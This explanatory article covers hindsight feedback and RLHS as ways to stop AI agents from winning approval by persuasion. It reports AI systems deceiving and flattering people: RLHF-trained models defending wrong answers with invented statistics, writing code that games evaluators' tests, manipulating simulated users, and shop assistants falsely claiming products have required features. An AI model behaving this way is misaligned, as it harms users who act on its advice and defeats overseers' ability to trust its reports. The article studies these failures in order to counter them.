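# Hindsight and outcome-based feedback as a check on persuasive AI agents

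## How an agent can win approval by persuasion

Hindsight feedback is a way of training and supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which an evaluator scores an action after seeing its consequences. The evaluator may be a person, often the system's user, or another model. The more common practice is immediate feedback, where the evaluator gives the score at the end of the interaction, before knowing the consequences. An agent, meaning any AI system whose actions, advice or explanations an evaluator scores, can then win approval either by serving the evaluator well or by convincing the evaluator that it has. Hindsight feedback is one remedy. A rival remedy is foresight approval, where the evaluator scores a proposed action on how good its expected consequences look, and what happens afterwards does not affect the score.

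### How ratings become behaviour

The standard method of training a language model on what people prefer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a model that already writes fluent answers. They draw two answers to the same prompt, ask a rater which is better, and repeat this thousands of times. They then fit a reward model, a second model that assigns a number to any answer, so that the numbers reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

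P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers the answer with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2; with equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance. Training then uses the reward model in place of the raters, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

In the last step the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the ideal result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. In this ideal case, training makes an answer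 more or less likely based only on its reward, and real training algorithms approximate this.

It follows that training will also spread any trait that happens to go along with reward. Take a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a user's false belief (the behaviour that researchers call sycophancy). Suppose a share p of the original model's answers have it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share changes by

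p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among answers with and without the trait, and Z is the average over all answers. The trait spreads exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) has a reassuring side, since a model that almost always corrects the false belief hardly drifts at all. The exponential is less reassuring. As β grows it gives more and more weight to the few best-rewarded answers, so a handful of very popular flattering answers can tip the balance even where flattery does worse on average. Optimization of this kind amplifies a bias without creating one. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias itself to the comparisons, and so to the people who made them.

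Winning approval by persuasion is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A rater's approval may be a fair guide to the quality of untuned answers, but it becomes a worse guide once answers are tuned to win approval, because tuning favours answers that look better than they are. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend and would not endorse.

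Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that preference training works well where a rater can see success at once, such as when the answer followed the instructions or the code ran. They expect problems with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear often differs from the one that serves her. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering model updates as a sign that these problems have reached deployed products.

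### The forecast inside a rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the value of advice depends on what the user does after hearing it and how that turns out. Unlike someone scoring a limerick, who has the whole of it in front of her, an evaluator who scores advice on the spot has to predict the outcome. She bases that prediction on her beliefs at the end of the conversation, which the agent has been shaping throughout. Liang and colleagues formalize this by defining the value an evaluator foresees separately from the value hindsight would assign.

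As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a buyer is considering an item that has a 0.3 probability of suiting her. Buying it is worth +1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. If she believes the probability is b, she expects buying to be worth b − (1 − b), or 2b − 1, so she buys when b is above 0.5. She won't buy if an honest adviser tells her the probability is 0.3, but she will if an overclaiming adviser convinces her it is 0.9.

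| | Honest adviser | Overclaiming adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's belief that the item suits | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| What she does | Does not buy | Buys |
| Value as it looks when she rates | 0 | 0.8 |
| Real expected value | 0 | −0.4 |

The buyer reasons correctly, since buying is the right decision given a belief of 0.9, and 0.8 is an honest rating. The only error is the belief itself, which the adviser inflated. The adviser doesn't have to intend to deceive. Training can teach it to oversell as long as it varies in how strongly it talks up products and stronger praise gets higher ratings.

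The RLHF formulas show how quickly training can amplify a modest preference for overclaiming. Suppose the reward equals the value as it appears at rating time. Raters who compare the two conversations then prefer the overclaiming one only 69% of the time. But if an agent starts out using the two styles equally often, training it with β = 5 makes it overclaim in 98% of conversations. Its average rating rises from 0.40 to 0.79, which looks like steady improvement to a developer who watches only the ratings, while the average real value to buyers falls from −0.20 to −0.39.

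Overclaiming harms the buyer when it raises her estimate that the item will suit her from below one half to above it. Had the item suited her with probability 0.6, she would have bought it on honest advice too, and the exaggeration would have done no harm beyond disappointment. The exaggerator would still have received the higher rating, 0.8 against 0.2. So an agent can learn to exaggerate on training cases where it does little damage, then do the same in cases like the first.

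### How far words move a judgment

Experiments with people support the premise that an agent's words shift judgments, though by less than a jump from 0.3 to 0.9. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems were too hard for most of them to check the answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

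Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, but their results are slightly more favorable than that. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. The published rates imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose less, from about 53% to about 58%, and with 25 people in each group that increase could be chance. The more telling result is that two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%, so the same model's arguments could help or hinder people depending on whether they included the case against.

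An agent can also raise people's confidence without increasing their knowledge. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule ("even numbers") and rated their confidence as they went. Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average among those who received confirming feedback and fell by 20.6 points among those who received disconfirming feedback. Participants who received sycophantic feedback were also less likely to discover the rule. An off-the-shelf GPT model raised confidence by 5.4 points, which was not statistically different from the increase in the deliberately confirming condition.

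These studies measure persuasion by models that were not trained on the participants' verdicts. Training on such verdicts is more worrying. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations in which developers reward a model directly for signals such as a user's thumbs-up. As the reward rose, the models developed manipulative strategies. Some encouraged users' self-destructive tendencies, and some steered users away from actions that would have led to bad ratings. Standard evaluations could miss this manipulation because it was targeted. Since the users were simulated, the results show what the incentive can produce but not how often real users would be manipulated.

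### The 2024 experiment on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test with human evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished between the reward developers want (here, correctness), the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the automatic proxy for that rating, which training optimizes. They then trained language models with about seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

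For the passage questions, the study tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and a general one fitted to preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each passage question, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

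| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained models got better at defending wrong choices, with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's, so laziness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, they improved at the task and misled people far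 less.

Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code. They found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward model never received the passage. On those questions, the trained model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check the answer against the passage, so training could reward only plausible argument.

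Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model. When they used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage, and had the language model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model and the old truncation, the reward hacking also disappeared, although accuracy hardly improved, so the original effect also depended on details other than the missing text. They did not rerun the human study, the task-specific reward model or the programming task, where the code had cut roughly a third of the problem statements.

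In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team stands by its claim. They reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a human rater with no time to read it. The second defence has some force for hurried raters, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. The human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to use it. Their error rates on the passage questions are best read as showing how well hurried people judge the answers of a model that learned to argue in training where neither it nor its reward model could usually tell which answer was right. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they regard feedback from users as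 a different and better-documented danger than feedback from paid annotators.

The buyer differs from Wen's evaluators in a way that matters for any remedy. The evaluators had a passage that determined the right answer, and people who read it without a time limit had supplied the answer key. The buyer can't find out whether the item suits her by reading more. She has to wait, or someone has to predict it for her without relying on the adviser.

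### Four moments for a score

An evaluator can score the adviser at four points, and the score for overclaiming changes with the choice.

| When the evaluator scores | What she has to go on | Average score for overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| On the plan, before the adviser speaks | The proposed pitch and her own estimate of the odds | −0.4, if her estimate is 0.3 |
| After the explanation | The pitch and the belief it produced | 0.8 |
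| After a simulated outcome | A consequence that a model generated | −0.4, if the model's odds are 0.3 |
| After the real outcome | What the item turned out to be like | −0.4 |

Honest advice scores 0 at every point, so three of the four moments rank the advisers correctly, while immediate feedback reverses the order. The plan gets the right score only as long as the agent hasn't influenced the evaluator's estimate. An agent that also writes the argument for its plan has another chance to influence it.

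When feedback is based on outcomes, the adviser's pitch still determines whether the buyer buys, but not whether the item suits her. Liang and colleagues rely on this separation when they propose replacing real outcomes with simulated ones, since the world model that simulates them doesn't need access to the conversation. But the world model's errors still affect the score. If it put the probability of a good fit at 0.7, overclaiming would score +0.4 on average, and training would again favour the overclaiming adviser. Real outcomes avoid that error, but they arrive late and one at a time, and three in ten overclaimed purchases will turn out well.

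## The argument for judging after the consequences are known

The overclaiming adviser earned its high rating because the buyer had to forecast how her purchase would turn out, and the adviser had shaped her forecast. After a month with the item, she has much less to forecast. Liang and colleagues build on this difference in their argument for hindsight feedback, which they posted in January 2025 and published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. People are less uncertain about outcomes they have already experienced, so an agent has less room to influence how they judge those outcomes.

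### Where the user's beliefs may enter the score

Liang and colleagues divide time into two phases. The user talks with the AI until step k, when she starts acting on what she heard. Only the acting phase counts towards her utility.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the buyer's case |
|---|---|---|
| s_t | The state of the world at step t | Whether the item suits her |
| a_t | What the user does at step t | Buys it, keeps it, sends it back |
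| o_t | What she observes of the world | The item, once she has unpacked it |
| z_t | Her internal state: beliefs, and also mood or attention | Her belief that the item suits her |
| θ | Her preferences, which the AI does not know at the start | What "suits her" means |
| r | The reward from a state and an action, given her preferences | +1 or −1 |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much next month counts against today |
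| N | The number of steps after k that count | How long she has had the item |

Human utility is the discounted sum of rewards over the acting phase:

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t; θ), for t from k to k + N

At each step, the user's internal state determines what she does, her action changes the world, and she updates her internal state after observing part of the result. Averaging U over all the ways these steps can go gives an expected utility, EU(s_k, z_k; θ), which depends on the state of the world and the user's state of mind when the conversation ends.

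The evaluator doesn't know the state of the world at step k, so someone has to supply odds for it. Liang and colleagues define two values that differ only in who does:

- Foresight value is the average of EU(s_k, z_k; θ) when s_k comes from b(s_k | z_k), the user's own belief about the world after the conversation.
- AI-expected hindsight value is the average of EU(s_k, z_k; θ) when s_k comes from P^W(s_k | z^W), the odds that a world model gives. Here z^W is the world model's internal state, meaning whatever information it works from.

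Both definitions keep the user's state of mind, z_k, inside EU because it governs what she does next. The paper's central idea is that, in the hindsight value, z_k no longer affects the outcomes of those actions. If an overclaiming adviser raises a buyer's belief that an item suits her to 0.9, she buys it under either definition. The foresight value uses her 0.9 as the probability that the item suits her and comes to 0.8, while the hindsight value uses the world model's 0.3 and comes to −0.4.

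The simulated buyer has to act on her inflated belief, or the score will not reflect the harm. If she also decided on the basis of the world model's 0.3, she would not buy, and overclaiming would score 0, the same as honest advice, even though the real buyer would still have made a bad purchase.

Hindsight also removes the reward for further exaggeration. Under immediate feedback, raising the buyer's belief from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the adviser's score from 0.8 to 0.98. Under hindsight, the score stays at −0.4. But hindsight does not reward honesty itself. If the item has a 0.6 chance of suiting the buyer, an honest pitch and an exaggerated one both lead her to buy, and both have a hindsight value of 0.2. Under this definition, an agent learns to bring about good decisions, and it learns to be honest only to the extent that lying leads to bad ones.

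### How long the evaluator has to watch

No evaluator can watch forever. Suppose she compares two AI policies, meaning two ways of advising, by their first N steps of consequences and ignores everything later. In the worst case, one policy would have earned the highest possible reward, r_max, at every step she missed, and the other the lowest, r_min. The difference she missed is then

(r_max − r_min)(γ^(N+1) + γ^(N+2) + …) = γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

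By the lemma in *RLHS*, the difference in utility she sees is within this distance of the true difference. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total utilities of two policies can differ by at most 20, and the error falls as follows.

| Steps watched (N) | Largest error | Share of the scale of 20 | Chance of preferring the better policy when the true gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 90% | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
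| 10 | 6.3 | 31% | 1% to nearly 100% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 11% | 45% to 99% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.5% | 87% to 89% |

The last column applies the theorem that follows from the lemma. Liang and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational evaluator, one who prefers the better of two outcomes more reliably the further apart they are. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in reward multiplied by a number κ that measures how consistent she is. (They write β, the letter used earlier for the strength of training.) The theorem says that her probability of preferring one outcome to another lies between

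1 / (1 + e^−κ(gap − error)) and 1 / (1 + e^−κ(gap + error))

where the error is the lemma's bound. With κ = 1 and a true gap of 2, an evaluator who could watch forever would choose the better policy 88% of the time. After 50 steps the theorem guarantees nearly that. After 20 steps it doesn't guarantee that she will choose the better policy more often than not.

The error shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on γ. When γ is 0.9, the evaluator needs 28 steps to bring the largest error below a twentieth of the scale. When γ is 0.99, which suits a user who cares almost as much about later steps as about the present one, she needs 298. If each step is a day after someone takes career advice, 298 steps is most of a year.

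### What the bound leaves out

Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, which fits the buyer badly. The evaluator in the lemma doesn't count consequences she hasn't seen, whereas the buyer forecasts them, and the adviser has been influencing that forecast. As it stands, the theorem therefore does not model persuasion.

Whatever the buyer forecasts for the steps she hasn't seen, both the forecast and the truth lie between the worst reward at every step and the best reward at every step, so her error about one policy is no larger than the lemma's bound. When she compares two policies, she may be too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other, so the bound doubles, to 12.6 at N = 10 and 0.19 at N = 50. The doubled bound is the one that matters for persuasion because it limits what an agent can gain by misleading her about the steps she hasn't seen. As N grows,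 it falls as fast as the original bound.

The assumption that the evaluator reads the outcome correctly can't be repaired in this way. The lemma concerns the rewards of states of the world, but the theorem concerns the rewards of what the evaluator observes. The two agree only if her observations reveal everything that the reward depends on. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which they don't. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The agent knew that a $950 model and a $770 model both had them, and that the listing for a $584 model didn't specify. After training on partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns only about the item the customer bought, the agent told the customer that only the $950 model met her requirement. She bought it, and the racks were adjustable. On the paper's measure of true utility she got 770/950, or 0.81 out of a possible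 1, but she couldn't discover this by using the dishwasher she bought, however large N is.

The case also blurs the distinction that Liang and colleagues draw between their subject, users who mispredict, and the problem that Lang and colleagues analysed in 2024, where an AI learns to withhold information because evaluators see only part of what is going on. The dishwasher customer correctly predicted that she would get adjustable racks, but the agent withheld the cheaper option, and hindsight about her purchase didn't reveal this. It would have helped to also show the evaluator the options the customer passed over, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight. An experimenter who wrote the product list can supply that information, but a shop's customer usually can't.

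The formulas also leave out the evaluator's memory of the conversation, since the reward depends only on the state, the action and the user's preferences. In the proposed procedure, however, she remembers the conversation and bases her feedback on both it and the simulated outcome. She may therefore give a charming adviser some credit for charm even after a disappointing purchase.

### Why an inaccurate world model might be good enough

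*RLHS* makes the surprising claim that its result holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model, errors included. The theorem can't support this claim because it contains no world model, so the support comes from a separate argument about independence. That argument requires that the probabilities P^W don't change when the agent's words to the user change. When the world model is a language model, *RLHS* suggests meeting this condition by leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The world model may still be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the agent tells the user, so the agent gains nothing by trying to distort it.

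Independence doesn't guarantee good advice. A world model that puts the buyer's odds at 0.7 when they are really 0.3 still rewards overclaiming. But every pitch that gets her to buy scores the same, whether it raises her belief to 0.55 or 0.99, so the agent can't increase its score by making the error worse.

How much the error matters depends on the decision. If the world model puts the probability of a good outcome at q, overclaiming scores 2q − 1 and honest advice scores 0, so any q below one half ranks the two advisers correctly. An estimate of 0.45 would be a poor forecast but still adequate for judging this sale. That may be part of why a smaller, less accurate world model still produced positive true utility in training, as Liang and colleagues report.

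The independence condition also rules out indirect influence from the conversation on the world model. To simulate a purchase, the world model needs the buyer's choice as input. If the input also includes her reason, "because it has 8K resolution", which repeats the adviser's claim, that claim can affect the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues also argue that hindsight simulation should improve as AI becomes more capable, because more capable models predict outcomes better, though they aren't generally better aligned. They think the method works with world models that are capable but "not necessarily aligned". This can be true only if neither training nor its own aims give the world model a stake in the agent's score.

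### Earlier statements of the idea

Alignment researchers had the idea of an evaluator with hindsight before anyone trained chatbots on ratings. Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent that takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly after long consideration. The overseer rarely has to rate anything, since the agent acts on a predicted rating without waiting to see the consequences. The imagined overseer can therefore have help that would be impractical for a real one, including powerful computers, many assistants and "the benefit of hindsight". In another version, which is closer to hindsight feedback, the overseer can go back and rate any past action, and the agent learns to predict those late ratings. Christiano thought this version promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

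The essay also describes a problem with hindsight ratings. An agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects the overseer to know for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action was best and 0 to the other, the agent gets the highest expected rating by driving, however bad a collapse would be, because driving is best 99% of the time. Christiano argues that the overseer should reward the action that was best given what was knowable in advance, or make the rating reflect how good or bad the outcomes are, and probably do both.

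His worry applies to the *RLHS* theorem, which concerns a choice between two outcomes that the evaluator can already see. A reward model has to learn from many such choices. Suppose a safe crossing is worth +1, a collapse −1,000, and staying put 0, and 1% of crossings end in collapse, so crossing is worth about −9 on average. An evaluator with κ = 1 prefers a safe crossing to staying put 73% of the time and never prefers a collapse. Crossing therefore wins about 72% of all comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them will score it above staying put. Each collapse loses only one comparison, however bad it is. This hardly matters in the shops that Liang and colleagues simulate, where utility stays between −1 and 1, but it would matter for medical or financial advice that carries a small risk of disaster.

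In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano also questions whether hindsight is needed. To evaluate an AI's action well enough to guide it, he argues, the evaluator must know everything that the AI knows, "and nothing more". His example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the AI has no idea which box to pick, an evaluator who has looked inside both can only reward it for luck. Similarly, an evaluator who knew that the adviser's own estimate was 0.3 could score overclaiming to the buyer at −0.4 immediately. Real outcomes would average the same score over many sales, but they would reward overclaiming in the three sales in ten where the buyer got lucky. On this view, hindsight is a substitute for knowing what the agent knows, and a useful one because an agent that profits from overclaiming has reason to hide its estimate.

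Later work on approval-directed agents didn't always give the evaluator hindsight. In a paper on decision theory, Oesterheld (2019) has the overseer score the agent after it has chosen an action, but not necessarily after the action has had its effects. Standard RLHF didn't rely on hindsight either. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces it to a 2017 paper by Christiano et al. that asked people to quickly compare short pieces of behaviour, with little reference to how anyone would use the result.

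### Theory from 2026

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* reaches the same diagnosis as Liang and colleagues by focusing on the user's judgment. It adds that some of the information users need to judge advice may appear only after they have followed it. It proposes collecting judgments at several points in time, but does not settle which of them to trust.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) goes further and tries to prove that text-based reward must go wrong. It assumes that the reward depends only on the text a model produces, that the user's utility depends only on the behaviour that follows, and that this behaviour varies. It concludes that models will, on average, promise more compliance than they deliver. The proof's first step is invalid. It claims that the assumptions about reward and utility make the reward always hackable, meaning that some change in the model would raise the reward and lower the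 utility. But suppose the text determines everything the user cares about, and the reward equals its value to her. Both assumptions hold, and behaviour can still vary in ways that don't matter to her, yet a higher reward always means higher utility. The theorem also needs the premise that text can earn reward without delivering value. Persuasion makes that premise true in the buyer's case, but someone has to show it for each kind of task. The theorem doesn't apply to hindsight feedback in any case, because the score then also depends on what happened.

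*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) also supports separating forecasts from judgments, but for a reason unrelated to manipulation. In the paper, a model called Jev chooses among possible actions. When a single call had to predict each action's consequences and judge them, Jev chose superficially attractive options. When ordinary code worked out the consequences and Jev only judged them, the share of games solved in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 31% to 87%. The code could run a copy of the game, though, so its forecasts were far more reliable than a language model's guess about whether a customer will like her television.

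Liang and colleagues' formulas also rest on assumptions that other writers dispute. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that any method aimed at long-term welfare must state whose welfare it serves, over what horizon and by which values. *RLHS* serves one user, over N steps discounted by γ, with values represented by a fixed θ. These choices are substantive. For example, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes which advice counts as good. The same paper warns against replacing people's immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of their long-term good, since comfort now is sometimes worth having. Liang and colleagues accept part of this point and suggest giving the simulation a model of each user, because people value the same outcome differently.

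The harder problem is the assumption that the conversation ends cleanly at step k. A shopping chat does end, and then the customer buys or doesn't. But Anderson and colleagues cite a widely reported account, which they credit to a 2025 piece by Ha, of a speculative late-night chat that grew over days into an all-consuming story. The assistant kept up the user's sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. An evaluator could pick any moment in those days as k and wait N steps, but the user's actions during those steps include going back to the assistant. The consequences then include more of the agent's words, so an evaluator who waits longer is also exposed to more of them.

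## Experiments that train models on simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues turned their argument into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), and tested it on chatbots that advise customers. A world model simulates the results of the advice, because letting real people experience the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical.

### One simulated shopping trip

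In the main setting, a customer consults a shop's assistant about three products of one kind, such as three televisions. Each has a price and eight features, and each feature can be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant sees the full table of features but the customer doesn't, so she has to ask. She has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions she also wants the cheapest product that meets it. The training data come from repeating four steps:

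1. The customer, played by a language model, talks to the assistant.
2. She thinks the advice over and buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. The world model generates the result, for instance that her new television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. She gives feedback on the service, remembering the conversation and knowing the result.

The immediate-feedback version, which represents ordinary RLHF, skips the third step. In both versions, the customer deals with two stores and picks the one whose service satisfied her more. This produces the same kind of comparisons that RLHF uses, so developers can keep the rest of the training process unchanged.

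The third step uses either partial hindsight, which covers only the product she bought, or oracle hindsight, which also covers the other two. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, and most of the published numbers come from it.

The open model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. The assistants were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and set aside 1,200 scenarios for testing.

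The researchers trained the assistants in two main ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the assistant write new answers and adjusts it in small steps towards those a reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the assistant more likely to give the preferred answer in each stored comparison, without using a reward model or generating new answers.

Two other settings follow the same template. In one, the assistant recommends restaurants with features such as a vegan menu or fresh pasta. In the other, it recommends online courses that may offer a certificate or mentoring.

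### Ratings and true utility in the shop

Liang and colleagues calculate true utility from the feature table, without asking raters. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. If the purchase has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. The dishwasher customer scored 0.81 by this formula.

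In one scenario, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available had it. The Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate feedback told her that two of them did, and she bought one for $1,021, which scores −1. The assistant trained on partial hindsight told her that none did, and she bought nothing, which scores 0.

The table gives the averages for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted from a five-point scale to one that runs from −1 to 1.

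| Training method | What the evaluator saw before giving feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Result simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Result simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Result simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A company that compared the PPO assistants on ratings would pick the one trained on immediate feedback, which averaged about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the other. But its customers' outcomes had an average score of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below 0, and none scores below −1, so at least 71% of its customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

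The hindsight results are good mainly by comparison. Customers who ignored the assistant and bought nothing would average 0, so a score of 0.18 is a modest improvement. The best possible average score depends on how many scenarios include a suitable product. If each feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, and an unspecified feature counts as missing, then about 70% of scenarios include a suitable product and a perfect adviser would average about 0.70. On those assumptions, the assistant trained on hindsight delivered roughly a quarter of the available benefit.

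Under immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO. This may be because PPO lets the assistant try new answers and settle on whichever ones the reward model overrates, whereas DPO can learn only from the stored answers. With partial hindsight, the two methods reached the same true utility, and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, came close at 0.16.

The third row of the table tests the claim that a flawed world model is good enough. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, and training on its simulations gave a true utility of 0.12, against 0.18 with the larger model. The reported margins of error just overlap, so the larger model may not have helped. With the smaller model, the rating was also further above the true utility, by 0.37 instead of 0.23, so the assistant may have earned slightly more undeserved approval when the simulations were worse. Either way, 0.12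 is far better than −0.71. But the task demanded little of the world model, which only had to work out whether a product met a stated requirement.

Liang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on restaurant and course tasks and found the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility. In the shop, oracle hindsight also aligned ratings with true utility.

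### A study with 200 people

Simulated customers might be more gullible than real ones, or might give different ratings from real ones once they know the outcome. Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. They compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten scenarios from the test set, ten participants dealt with one model and ten with the other.

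Each participant played a customer with an assigned requirement. She could ask about the feature she needed, ask about the price, or decide immediately, and the assistant answered with replies the researchers had generated in advance. After deciding, she rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

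| Average | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the study's strongest evidence for the argument about forecasts. With about 100 people per model, a gap of 0.05 in average ratings is well within chance, so people couldn't tell a model that left them worse off from one that left them better off until they knew what they had bought. Early ratings had no detectable relationship to true utility among people who used the first model, but they did among people who used the second, presumably because those people had more accurate expectations. If so, training on hindsight can also make immediate ratings more informative.

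The first row also suggests that real customers may reward exaggeration less than the simulated raters whose feedback pushed the assistants towards it. The simulated raters gave nearly perfect scores to the Llama-2-7B assistants trained on immediate feedback, but real people rated the Llama-3-8B version no higher than the model it was compared with. The comparison is loose because the models differ.

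Liang and colleagues report very small p-values for the later rating, true utility and regret, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility. These p-values overstate the certainty because the replies were written in advance, so people who asked the same question in the same scenario would have read the same answer. The study therefore sampled many people's reactions but only ten scenarios' worth of each model's behaviour. The differences are large enough that their direction is probably right, but ten scenarios are too few to estimate their size precisely.

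Across the ten scenarios, the rate of hallucination (false claims by the model) was 80% for the model trained on immediate feedback and 0% for the model trained on simulated consequences. However, 23% of the second model's buyers wanted to return what they had bought, so accurate statements didn't prevent every bad purchase. The purchases were also imaginary, and participants spent none of their own money. The whole session took about five minutes, so "after the outcome" here means moments after the sale, not after a month of using the product.

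### Tests outside the shop

Liang and colleagues then tested assistants trained only on shopping conversations for general truthfulness. One test, TruthfulQA, contains questions that often lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. In the version they used, the model chooses between one true and one false answer. The assistants trained on partial hindsight scored higher than the original models, and those trained on immediate feedback scored lower.

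HaluEval asks a model to recognise whether a given text contains a hallucination. For Llama-3-8B, the share of correct verdicts was as follows.

| Llama-3-8B | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shopping training | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After immediate feedback | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| After partial hindsight | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The original model was already not much better than chance at this task, and immediate feedback brought it down to about chance on two of the three parts. Hindsight improved scores by one to four points. HaluEval also measures whether a model can spot false statements, not whether it makes them.

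Liang and colleagues tested the models on the hallucination, sycophancy and privacy parts of TrustLLM, a broader set of tests. They report that hindsight training did better than RLHF on all three. In one privacy test, the model judges whether a use of personal information is acceptable, and its score is the correlation between its judgments and the reference judgments. The original model scored 0.615, the model trained with immediate feedback scored 0.603, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.664, slightly above GPT-4's 0.634.

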